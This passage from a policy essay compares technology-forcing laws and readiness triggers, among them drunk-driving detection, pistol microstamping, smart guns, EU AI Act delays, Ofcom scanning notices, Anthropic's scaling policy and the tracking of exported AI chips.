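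Congress also gave the first duty to an agency when it tried to stop drunk driving. A law of November 2021 gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) three years to write a standard requiring new cars to detect impaired drivers and stop or limit the car. The technology must be passive, meaning that it works without any action by the driver. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline, even though 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the common US alcohol limit. Carmakers do not have to install the technology until the agency issues the standard.

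NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), stated that no car in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. NHTSA and the car industry have been working together on breath and touch sensors since 2008. But the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) asserts in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that the technology "already exists today". Both statements may be true if MADD means prototypes and NHTSA means a product accurate enough to put in every car.

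The accuracy requirement is demanding because so few trips involve a drunk driver. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion car trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or roughly one in 1,800 trips. Suppose a device misjudged one driver in 1,000, whether sober or drunk. It would correctly stop about 127 million trips and wrongly stop about 227 million, so nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA estimates fewer errors at that accuracy, millions to tens of millions a year, but doesn't show its calculation. It knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

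NHTSA also has no way to test compliance. US law requires a test procedure specific enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether its car will pass. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates the breath of a drunk person, but it can't study how a vehicle affects the readings because it has no production cars with alcohol sensors. Carmakers have little reason to sell such cars until they know what the test will be.

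The law allows NHTSA an extension of up to three years and requires it to report to Congress every year, with an expected timetable, until it issues a rule. The February 2026 report gives no date, and its conclusion that the technology is not ready relies partly on industry experts. In January 2026, the House rejected an attempt to block funding for the mandate, according to the Dallas Express's *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*.

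In 2007 California's legislature required manufacturers to design new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp a microscopic code on the case of each cartridge they fired, so that police could trace the gun from a case left at a crime scene. The code had to identify the pistol's make, model and serial number, and had to appear in at least two places on the pistol. The requirement was due to start in 2010 if the state's Department of Justice certified that more than one manufacturer could use the technology free of patent restrictions.

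The certificate was issued in May 2013. The state's Attorney General later acknowledged that it concerned only patents and did not confirm that the technology was available. An industry group sued, relying on a maxim in California's Civil Code that "the law never requires impossibilities". In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), the California Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that nobody could comply, and still upheld the statute. It held that the maxim helps courts interpret a law and can sometimes justify an exception, but does not allow them to strike the law down.

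The state's lawyers had argued that legislatures often pass laws to force innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *California Supreme Court throws out lawsuit challenging unusual bullet identification law*. The ruling protects that power and leaves it to legislators to fix a deadline that proves impossible to meet. The court did not consider whether the requirement was constitutional or whether the state was right to issue its certificate.

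Manufacturers responded by not introducing new models in California. They could keep selling old designs because the law exempted pistols already on the state's approved list. The list shrank by about half while the requirement was in force, according to industry figures relayed in *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol*, from the gun-trade site CAT Outdoors. In 2023 the legislature replaced the requirement with one that depends on official findings about whether the technology is viable and available.

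### What distinguished the converter

| | Catalytic converter | Container scanning | Alcohol detection | Cartridge marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and date | 90% cut in two pollutants by the 1975 model year | All US-bound containers by July 2012 | Federal standard by November 2024 | New pistol models from 2010, if certified |
| Prototype | Rudimentary converter by the late 1950s; one test car within the limits by 1972 | Scanners existed, but no system had worked at the scale of a large port | Research sensors, none both passive and accurate enough | Engraved firing pins, with disputed reliability |
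| Competing suppliers | Several catalyst and reactor makers, and rival carmakers | Scanner makers could sell only where ports agreed to scan | A joint research programme and at least one separate camera system | Few; existing studies used one manufacturer's stamps |
| Measuring success | Grams per mile on a prescribed test | Easy to count scans, hard to know what they miss | No test procedure yet | Legibility is measurable; real-world error rates are unknown |
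| People trying to defeat it | Few, though some owners might neglect maintenance | Smugglers and terrorists | Some drunk drivers | Some people who use guns in crimes |
| Waiver | One year, on strict conditions, with interim limits | Renewable every two years | Up to three years, then annual reports | None after certification, but old models exempt |

A prototype alone clearly wasn't enough, since scanners and engraved firing pins existed too. The catalytic converter also had suppliers who would profit if the rule stayed in force, and their test results gave the EPA evidence to weigh against the carmakers' claims. Cartridge marking had little support of this kind. Its co-inventor put the cost at $3 to $10 per gun, while industry representatives spoke of price increases above $200, and there was no established market against which to check either figure.

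Because the EPA could measure progress in grams per mile, it could replace an unattainable limit with a weaker one that still forced carmakers to act. DHS could in principle have accepted a lower scanning rate as an interim target, but the statute required 100% scanning, with complete postponement as the alternative.

The waivers help explain what happened at each deadline. DHS could renew its extension repeatedly, so each new date put little pressure on anyone. California had no waiver, but the result was no better because manufacturers could get by selling their old models. US carmakers had a delay of only one year, with a firm limit after it, and had no comparable way to keep selling old designs.

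### When someone wants the method to fail

If a catalytic converter works on representative cars in realistic conditions, engineers can predict fairly well how it will perform on millions of others, because carbon monoxide does not adapt to the catalyst. People subject to a verification method, however, may study it and change their behaviour. A successful demonstration therefore shows only that the method withstands the evasions the testers tried.

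Cartridge marking illustrates the difference. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US measurement agency, reviewed the existing research for Congress. NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026) quotes NIST's finding that the technology is "highly susceptible to deliberate circumvention". Someone can remove the code from the firing pin with a sharpening stone or small file, or replace the pin, and the gun still fires. NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, opposes the law, but the weakness it describes is easy to check.

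CAT Outdoors notes that NIST also recorded evidence in the method's favour. Some studies found legible codes after as many as 2,500 shots, and state reviews in California and New Jersey judged the technology viable. These findings concern untouched pins. Even if every untouched pin left a readable mark, a manufacturer still wouldn't know how many criminals would file the pin down. Many might not bother, so the method could help in some investigations. But nobody has run a large, independent blind trial that would give a reliable error rate.

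Partial success is also worth less when people can choose where to evade. Converters that fell short of the intended cut in emissions still delivered 83% of it, but a scanning programme that covered 83% of ports might stop very little smuggling if smugglers knew which ports it missed. Random checks reduce this problem, because smugglers can't tell which containers inspectors will choose.

A deadline can make a firm spend money on a method, but evaders also learn from it what to prepare for. The legislature would have to specify which attacks the method must withstand, and some of them may not exist yet when it passes the law. The firm bound by the rule may itself prefer a weak check. If an AI developer has to build the monitor for its own data centre, a better monitor could expose its own violations. Carmakers could have a similar motive, and Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise emissions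 tests and cheat on them. Regulators could catch this by measuring exhaust on the road, but there may be no equivalent measurement for a computing job that an operator has successfully disguised.

### How much four cases can prove

The one success and three troubled laws are contrasting examples rather than a representative sample, so they do not show how often technology-forcing succeeds. All four come from the United States, where firms and agencies often fight over such rules in court. The alcohol mandate is also unfinished, and it may look slow rather than mistaken if a good sensor reaches the market in 2028.

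The converter had advantages on nearly every row of the table, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. Other differences, such as the size of the market at stake or how willing the agency was to fight, may have mattered as much. Gerard and Lave, who compared US rules on car emissions and car safety, argue that the way an agency implements such a policy strongly affects which technologies firms develop and adopt.

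The cases also give only limited support to the argument about evasion. Container scanning stalled because of problems with ports, trade and equipment before smugglers had a chance to defeat it, and alcohol detection has stalled mainly over accuracy. There is direct evidence of easy evasion only for the cartridge mark, and that law was not tested in practice because manufacturers refused to build new models.

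## Duties that begin when a method is declared ready

A legislature that doesn't want to guess when a method will be ready can replace a fixed deadline with a readiness trigger, a provision under which a duty begins only once someone has declared a method or standard available. Under California's cartridge-marking law, for example, manufacturers had no duty until the state's Department of Justice issued its certificate about patents.

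Suppose a law on AI-generated text said: "Providers shall watermark all text that their systems generate from 12 months after the agency certifies that a reliable watermark is available, and in any case from 1 January 2030." The agency decides whether a reliable watermark is available, but the duty starts in 2030 even if it never certifies one. The clause doesn't specify what evidence the agency needs, so it could rely on a single laboratory study or insist on a trial with millions of users.

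### Who gains when the method is late

Suppose the watermarking duty would cost a provider €1 million a month. If the law had no final date, the provider would save that amount for every month the certificate was late. It could delay the certificate without doing anything improper, for instance by keeping its best engineers off the standards committee, asking for another round of tests, or withholding data that only it has. If the law set a fixed date, the provider would want the standard early, because it would have to comply with or without one.

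With a final date, a firm that stalls can gain at most the months between the earliest possible start and that date. Some firms also want the method finished sooner. A company that sells watermarks would profit from the certificate, as catalyst makers profited from emission limits. A small provider may want a standard because it can't afford to work out the law for itself. But deliberate stalling is hard to prove, since some requests for more tests are reasonable.

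### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU nearly adopted a readiness trigger for a central part of its AI Act, the requirements for high-risk AI systems. These requirements cover data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Annex III of the Act lists some of these systems, covering uses such as hiring, education, credit and biometrics. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

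The requirements are broad, and technical standards were supposed to explain how to meet them. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed that date. Many national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the duties and the bodies that would assess products.

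On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the first duties were due to begin, the European Commission proposed to postpone them. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have started the duties only after the Commission adopted a decision "confirming that adequate measures in support of compliance" were available.

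| | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the decision, but no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, but no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The proposal left the Commission a lot of discretion. According to its preamble, the supporting measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (substitute technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) and Commission guidelines. Since the Commission controls the last two, it could arguably have declared the measures adequate before any standard was finished. It could also have waited for a complete set of standards, because the proposal did not define "adequate".

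The final dates limited the trigger's effect. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. If the Commission had adopted its decision that day, the Annex III duties would have begun in late January 2027, about ten months before the final date. A firm that slowed the standards could therefore have gained ten months at most. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected the Annex III date.

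*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), describes how businesses disagreed about what should trigger the duties. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the dates to depend on standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates and proposed the latest ones the Commission's text would have allowed. Those dates would have given firms certainty without making them comply any sooner than under the Commission's text.

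Consumer and civil-society groups objected mainly to the delay itself. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was a strategy of "deregulate to accelerate". He argued that a biased model might deny someone a loan without that person ever knowing. The consumer organisation BEUC also criticised the postponement. The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. This estimate does not include losses to people denied loans by a biased model.

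The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options that could be meaningfully compared. National governments and Parliament soon chose a different option. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark agreed with fixed dates but wanted guidance at least six months before the duties began. On 13 March 2026, the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted fixed dates as its position.

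Parliament's two lead negotiators accepted that the late standards made a postponement necessary, but they wanted the dates written into the law (PPC Land, *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*). Parliament backed this position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026), citing predictability and legal certainty (SCL, *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes*, 2026). Support was weaker on 16 June, when 423 members voted for the final text, 57 voted against and 174 abstained (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The EU published the law on 24 July, and it took effect six days before the duties were originally due to begin.

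The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains no readiness trigger for the high-risk duties. Its preamble calls for the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but the duties start on fixed dates even if it fails. Firms now have a reason to want the standards finished, if they believe the dates will hold. They may doubt this because the original Act also had fixed dates, and the EU moved them when the standards were late.

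Guidance could again arrive shortly before the duties begin. The regulation gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to explain how providers should monitor their systems after sale. That is only three months before the Annex III duties begin, and Denmark had asked for six.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because the duties generally do not cover systems on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly. A company could put a hiring system on the market in November 2027 and keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements. Once the provider has lawfully sold one unit, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private employers and banks have no such deadline. The EU's postponement of the Annex III duties gave firms 16 more months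 to launch exempt systems. California's exemption for old pistol models had a similar effect.

### New Jersey's smart-gun law

New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 imposed a much harsher duty once a technology became available, and set no final date. The legislature passed it to encourage the development of personalised handguns, or smart guns, which fire only for an authorised user. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) explains that once such guns were "available" anywhere in the United States, every handgun sold in New Jersey would have to be a smart gun within 30 months.

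*N.J. Might Make "Smart Gun" Mandate Smarter* (2015), in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom, gives the period as three years and the trigger as the delivery of a single qualifying handgun. *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, from Giffords, a group that campaigns against gun violence, adds that the state's Attorney General first had to approve the technology. The first sale could therefore have led to restrictions on other handguns, but only through that approval.

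A shop in another state could thus help end the sale of ordinary handguns in New Jersey by selling one smart gun. This gave opponents of the law a reason to stop anyone in the country from selling one. In 2014 a Maryland gun dealer planned to stock the Armatix iP1, a pistol that works only near a special wristwatch, but dropped the plan after receiving death threats. The pistol was already on sale in Europe, but MPR News reported in June 2014 that American shops did not carry it, partly because of New Jersey's law.

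The Attorney General then had to decide whether the iP1 was a personalised handgun, which the law defined as one that only an authorised or recognised user could fire. According to NRA-ILA (2023), the Attorney General found in 2014 that it was not, because anyone could fire it while the watch was in range. That was a fair reading, and it also spared the state a restriction that some of its supporters no longer wanted. In May 2014 the State Senate's majority leader, Loretta Weinberg, had offered to change the law (NRA-ILA, *N.J. 'smart gun' law may be reversed*, 2014).

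The law remained in force until 2019 but never restricted a sale. When Governor Phil Murphy signed its replacement that July, he said the old law had put "enormous" pressure on manufacturers not to do the necessary research, according to GunsAmerica's *NJ Gun Stores Must Now Sell Smart Guns*. The new bill's sponsors argued that the threatened ban on other handguns had made smart guns harder to buy.

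It is hard to tell how much the law's trigger contributed to the failure. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry group that sued California over cartridge marking, said in 2019 that it did not yet see demand for smart guns. If that was right, few shops would have stocked them under any law. But low demand doesn't explain why people threatened a dealer who wanted to sell them.

The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019) still made dealers' duties depend on an approved product, but it changed those duties. A state commission sets performance standards and keeps a list of approved smart guns. With limited exceptions, every gun dealer in the state has to offer at least one gun from the list, and dealers may keep selling ordinary handguns. Approval now gets a manufacturer's gun into shops without taking other guns away from buyers. The gun industry still opposed the requirement,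 but it had much less to fear from the first approval.

### Accredited technology in the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, the power to issue a "technology notice" to an online service. As Ofcom's *Consultation* explains, a notice can require the service to use a particular technology to find terrorist or child sexual abuse content, or to develop technology to find child sexual abuse content. The power covers child sexual abuse content in private messages, but terrorist content only where users share it publicly.

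Ofcom, or a body it appoints, must accredit any technology that Ofcom requires a service to use. The accreditor checks the technology against minimum standards of accuracy, which the government sets after taking Ofcom's advice. Ofcom must also conclude that a notice requiring the technology is necessary and proportionate. The Act sets no deadline for any of these steps.

The power was controversial because services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. These services can't scan messages on their servers, so scanning software would probably have to check them on the user's phone before encryption. Security experts warned that others could exploit such software, and Signal threatened to leave the UK. In September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where scanning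 was technically feasible and an accredited technology existed. Some newspapers reported this as a retreat, but the government denied that its policy had changed.

Officials then took almost three years to produce the accuracy standards. Ofcom's consultation on them ended in March 2025, and Ofcom was still reviewing the responses at the end of that year, according to its annual report. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* reports that in February 2026 the power was not yet operational and Ofcom had issued no notices.

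Ofcom published its guidance and its advice to the government on 8 May 2026. It recommended audit-based accreditation and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An audit may be quicker and cheaper, but its value depends heavily on the evidence the technology's developer supplies. The government published the final standards on 4 September in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

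Ofcom's *Technology accreditation feasibility study report* points out that, even once standards are published, Ofcom cannot order a messaging service to scan until it has an accreditation scheme and some technology has passed. The encrypted services were also worried about security as well as accuracy. A scanner might identify abuse images almost perfectly and still create a security weakness on every phone that runs it. Ofcom would presumably have to consider that risk when deciding whether a notice requiring scanning was proportionate.

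Messaging companies benefited from the delay, but according to the official record, it happened because the government and Ofcom hadn't finished their work. A readiness trigger can therefore hold up a duty for years even if nobody tries to obstruct it. Ofcom couldn't use its power to make a company develop technology in the meantime, because its *Technology Notices consultation* makes the accuracy standards a precondition for any technology notice.

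### When dangerous capability starts the duty

AI companies have written safety policies under which a duty begins when a model becomes capable of something dangerous, whether or not anyone has developed a suitable safeguard. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that this voluntary policy defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures each level required. The policy's original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its ability to take those measures.

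When a duty begins only once a method is declared ready, the firm saves money until then, and the public bears the risk. Under Anthropic's original policy, by contrast, a missing safeguard would have delayed the company's own models, so the company had a strong reason to develop safeguards early.

A readiness trigger keeps a duty from starting while officials are unsure whether a standard is adequate, whereas a capability trigger can start the duty while the evidence is still unclear. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did.

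A capability trigger has its own weak points. The company has an incentive to conclude that its model is below the threshold, and it usually runs the tests itself. Those tests can also become obsolete, as some tests of hacking ability have. If the trigger is set out in a policy the company wrote, the company can also change that policy.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy, which removed the commitment to pause. An executive told TIME that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

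Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review. It also separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Outsiders may learn more about the risks under this version than before. But a report does not stop a company from training or releasing a model when the safeguards are missing, as the pause was meant to do.

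The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth much. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company had always expected to revise the policy as it learned. A critic who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, accepted that employees had said so, but complained that they had never made the policy conditional on other companies adopting similar ones, and that Anthropic could have written this condition into the text from the start.

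The critic seems right about the wording. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen that a pause might let them get ahead. Anthropic's argument about the consequences is stronger. If one developer stops and the others continue, the world may get equally dangerous models from companies that take less care. That depends on how close the competitors are and whether a pause would influence them, both hard to know in advance.

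A law that applied a capability trigger to every developer would weaken the argument about competitors, at least within one country. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators were involved. A law would also be harder to change than a company's pledge. Anthropic could drop its pledge by publishing a new document, while the EU needed eight months and the agreement of Parliament and the Council to postpone its high-risk duties. But developers facing an expensive pause would have a strong reason to lobby for a postponement, and the EU granted one when only the cost of complying without finished standards was at stake.

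## Location checks on exported AI chips

The Chip Security Act, the US bill on tracking exported AI chips, combines a deadline, a feasibility clause and later reviews of better methods. How well it would work depends on a few phrases in the bill and on the leading method for locating a chip, which is to time its response to a signal.

### How a delay limits a chip's distance

In ping-based location verification, a trusted computer at a known place, called the landmark server, sends the chip a random number in a digitally signed message. The server's signature lets the chip check that the message is genuine. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the answer. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare an answer in advance, and the key shows which chip replied. The server measures how long the exchange took.

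Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a server receives a chip's answer 20 milliseconds after sending a request, the signals can have travelled at most 200,000 × 0.020 = 4,000 km. This is the round trip, so the chip is at most 2,000 km from the server. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. The true distance is usually much shorter, because the chip needs time to compute its answer and cables rarely run straight.

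Suppose a company is licensed to use its chips in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives a chip's answer in 20 milliseconds. An answer from Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, so the chip can't be there. If a slow network delayed the answer to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, and the check would no longer rule out Shenzhen. A smuggler can easily make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem nearer without a faster route or a stolen key.

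Radio and laser links are faster because their signals travel through air or space at nearly 300,000 km per second. A chip using one could be 3,000 km from the server and still answer within 20 milliseconds, so a well-equipped smuggler in Shenzhen could in principle answer in time. The regulator could accept only answers that arrive within 5 milliseconds, which would put the chip within 750 km of the server even over the faster link. But the regulator would then need more servers, closer to the approved sites.

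Satellite positioning, such as GPS, is far more precise, but it is poorly suited to data centres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that walls block the satellite signal and that GPS is easy to spoof by feeding the receiver a false position. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that signal timing is much less precise but harder to fake, and still precise enough to help enforce export controls. IAPS also estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

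### What the check misses

A later paper, IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, separates three things an export regulator might want to know: where a chip is, who has it, and what they use it for. A ping helps only with the location. If a Chinese company rents computing time on a chip in Malaysia, the chip will still pass the location check. Export officials have to deal with such rentals separately, for instance by requiring a licence for remote access.

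A chip can't respond to a ping when it is switched off, so pings reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, so chips there can't respond either. The regulator therefore has to decide how to treat chips that don't respond.

Suppose that, of a million exported chips, smugglers have diverted 20,000 and stopped them from responding to location checks, while another 50,000 don't respond for innocent reasons. Fewer than three in ten of the unresponsive chips would then be smuggled, so a regulator could hardly punish every owner of one. It could still look for patterns in where the chips came from. If 5,000 of them had gone through the same reseller, for example, inspectors would know whom to visit first.

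Stolen keys are a more serious problem. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. The thief could then put the key into an ordinary computer in Singapore and ship the chip to China. With the key, the computer would answer correctly, and it would answer quickly because it is close to the server.

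Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics, or fingerprint, instead of by a stored key. Their early version re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but a real system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, and some owners might try to imitate another chip's fingerprint.

### What CSET's cost comparison found

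CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, found that only pings and physical inspections met its four criteria. Roughly, an outsider must be able to confirm the result, the result must be precise enough, the method must resist cheating, and the regulator must be able to keep checking.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling how much pings and physical inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The advantage of pings should grow as companies export more chips, because an inspector has to keep travelling to every site, whereas a server can check another chip at very little cost.

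The ranking is probably right, but the number of scenarios shouldn't inspire too much confidence in it. Simulations can vary the price of a visit or the share of chips that smugglers divert, but they can't show how often organised smugglers would defeat a ping system, and there is little real experience of this. If smugglers learned to copy keys cheaply, pings would detect far fewer diverted chips for the same money. CSET also recommends keeping physical inspections as a supplement, mainly to investigate leads.

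Feldgoise and colleagues are cautious about the overall benefit of location checks. They judge the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argue that the checks have significant shortcomings that people have paid too little attention to. Their cost estimate seems higher than IAPS's $1 million, perhaps because an enforcement programme involves much more than software. The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that this might deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much.

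The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office that would receive leads from a ping system, has extremely limited resources, according to Transformer. The system could therefore produce a long list of suspicious chips that nobody has time to visit.

Someone also has to know where each chip is supposed to be. Chip designers often do not sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, each of which might assume that another is keeping track. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after resale. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would also have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest when it checks on its customers.

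For the first stage, CSET recommends letting each responsible company choose its own method. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the method should still have to meet all four criteria, which only two methods do for now. After a testing period, BIS could require the best method or continue to let companies choose. This approach would reduce the risk of committing to a poor method early, but BIS would have to run or supervise several systems at once and compare results that companies had produced in different ways.

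### From the first draft to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version of the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Existing export rules, which limit chip performance, would determine which chips it covered. Licence holders would also have to report credible information that someone had moved a chip, passed it to another user or tampered with it.

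Cotton's bill also required Commerce to assess, within a year, mechanisms besides location checks, including ways to verify what a chip was computing and ways to alter how a stolen chip worked. If Commerce found any of them appropriate, it had to require them within two more years. Checks on what a chip was computing were mostly at the laboratory stage even in 2026, so the bill made that duty depend on Commerce's finding rather than a fixed date.

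The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a different text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clause, which allowed a year instead of 180 days and required "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. The text let Commerce accept on-site audits as well as pings.

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. A smuggler who knew the date could move the evidence, or perhaps borrow enough chips to pass the count. The criticism is sound, but Commerce could solve the problem in its regulations, because the word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits. Rehman also assumes, without giving evidence, that industry pressure lengthened the deadline.

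On 28 June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a longer version, published as the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It gives Commerce 210 days to study possible mechanisms and report to Congress. Commerce must then propose regulations by day 270 and make them final by the end of the first year, which leaves about three months to consider comments.

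| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | One year after enactment, following a 210-day study |
| What a chip product needs | Location verification | Reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it | The same as in March |
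| Limit on what Commerce can require | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same techniques, as far as consistent with the study's recommendations |
| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms that verify location | On-site audits or inventories, pings and other options | On-site audits or inventories, attestations, pings, or others that Commerce finds convincing |

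An attestation is a company's own statement that it can account for all its chips. The June text allows attestations only from US-headquartered companies, their subsidiaries or others that Commerce considers reliable, and calls for proof of continuous control over the chips. An attestation that nobody else checked would presumably fail CSET's criteria. But the risk may be small where a large American cloud company runs its own data centre abroad, because the company would have a lot to lose by lying.

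Commerce can also require different mechanisms from different companies and regions. For example, it could accept attestations from that cloud company and require pings from an unfamiliar reseller. Because Commerce chooses from the list of options, a company can't count on being allowed to use the cheapest one.

The June text is weaker than Cotton's on later improvements. Commerce must assess possible enhancements within two years and then annually for three more years, but it "may" require them, where the 2025 bill used "shall". The list of methods to assess no longer includes workload checks, though a catch-all category could still cover them. The text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning.

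Another addition is a waiver that would let Commerce suspend any of the requirements. Commerce would first have to find that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions concern the chip market, so the waiver would be poorly suited to a situation in which pings turned out not to work.

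Shao (2026), in an April law-journal note, criticised the Act for ambiguous language and a lack of enforcement mechanisms. The June amendment is stricter about penalties and makes any violation a breach of the main US export-control law. It also lets Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be and a reasonable time for repairs has passed. This would cover chips that stop responding. Commerce could also keep a record of every chip's location and user, which might later help to verify a treaty.

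A senior House Republican released the final text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that its more than 4,000 pages include requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. Judging by news accounts, the final text still allows a choice of methods. The bill then still needed votes in Congress and the president's signature.

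Other parts of the defence bill would make the checks more important. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and have Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. The ban would give Chinese buyers more reason to pay smugglers. The licences would cover rented computing time, which pings do not detect.

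### Nvidia and its trade association

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the tracking mandates in the same month that the House committee passed its text. Representative Bill Foster's account of what Nvidia had told him came out eight months later. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Nvidia's representatives were working with Foster on technical questions, and he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster did not ask them why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

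If the account is accurate, it counters the association's suggestion that the mandates might be infeasible, but it doesn't show that the system would catch smugglers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence tool could help customers see where their chips were, but declined to say whether it could prevent smuggling. The association may also have been thinking of the whole mandate, including resellers and foreign data laws, not just the ping.

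Outside opinion has also been divided. Soon after the bill's introduction, *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argued that location tracking was not a viable solution and might do more harm than good. A former Intel firmware engineer took the opposite view in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The engineer thought an update to the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would be enough, and that the check would have some value even if it was not fully secure.

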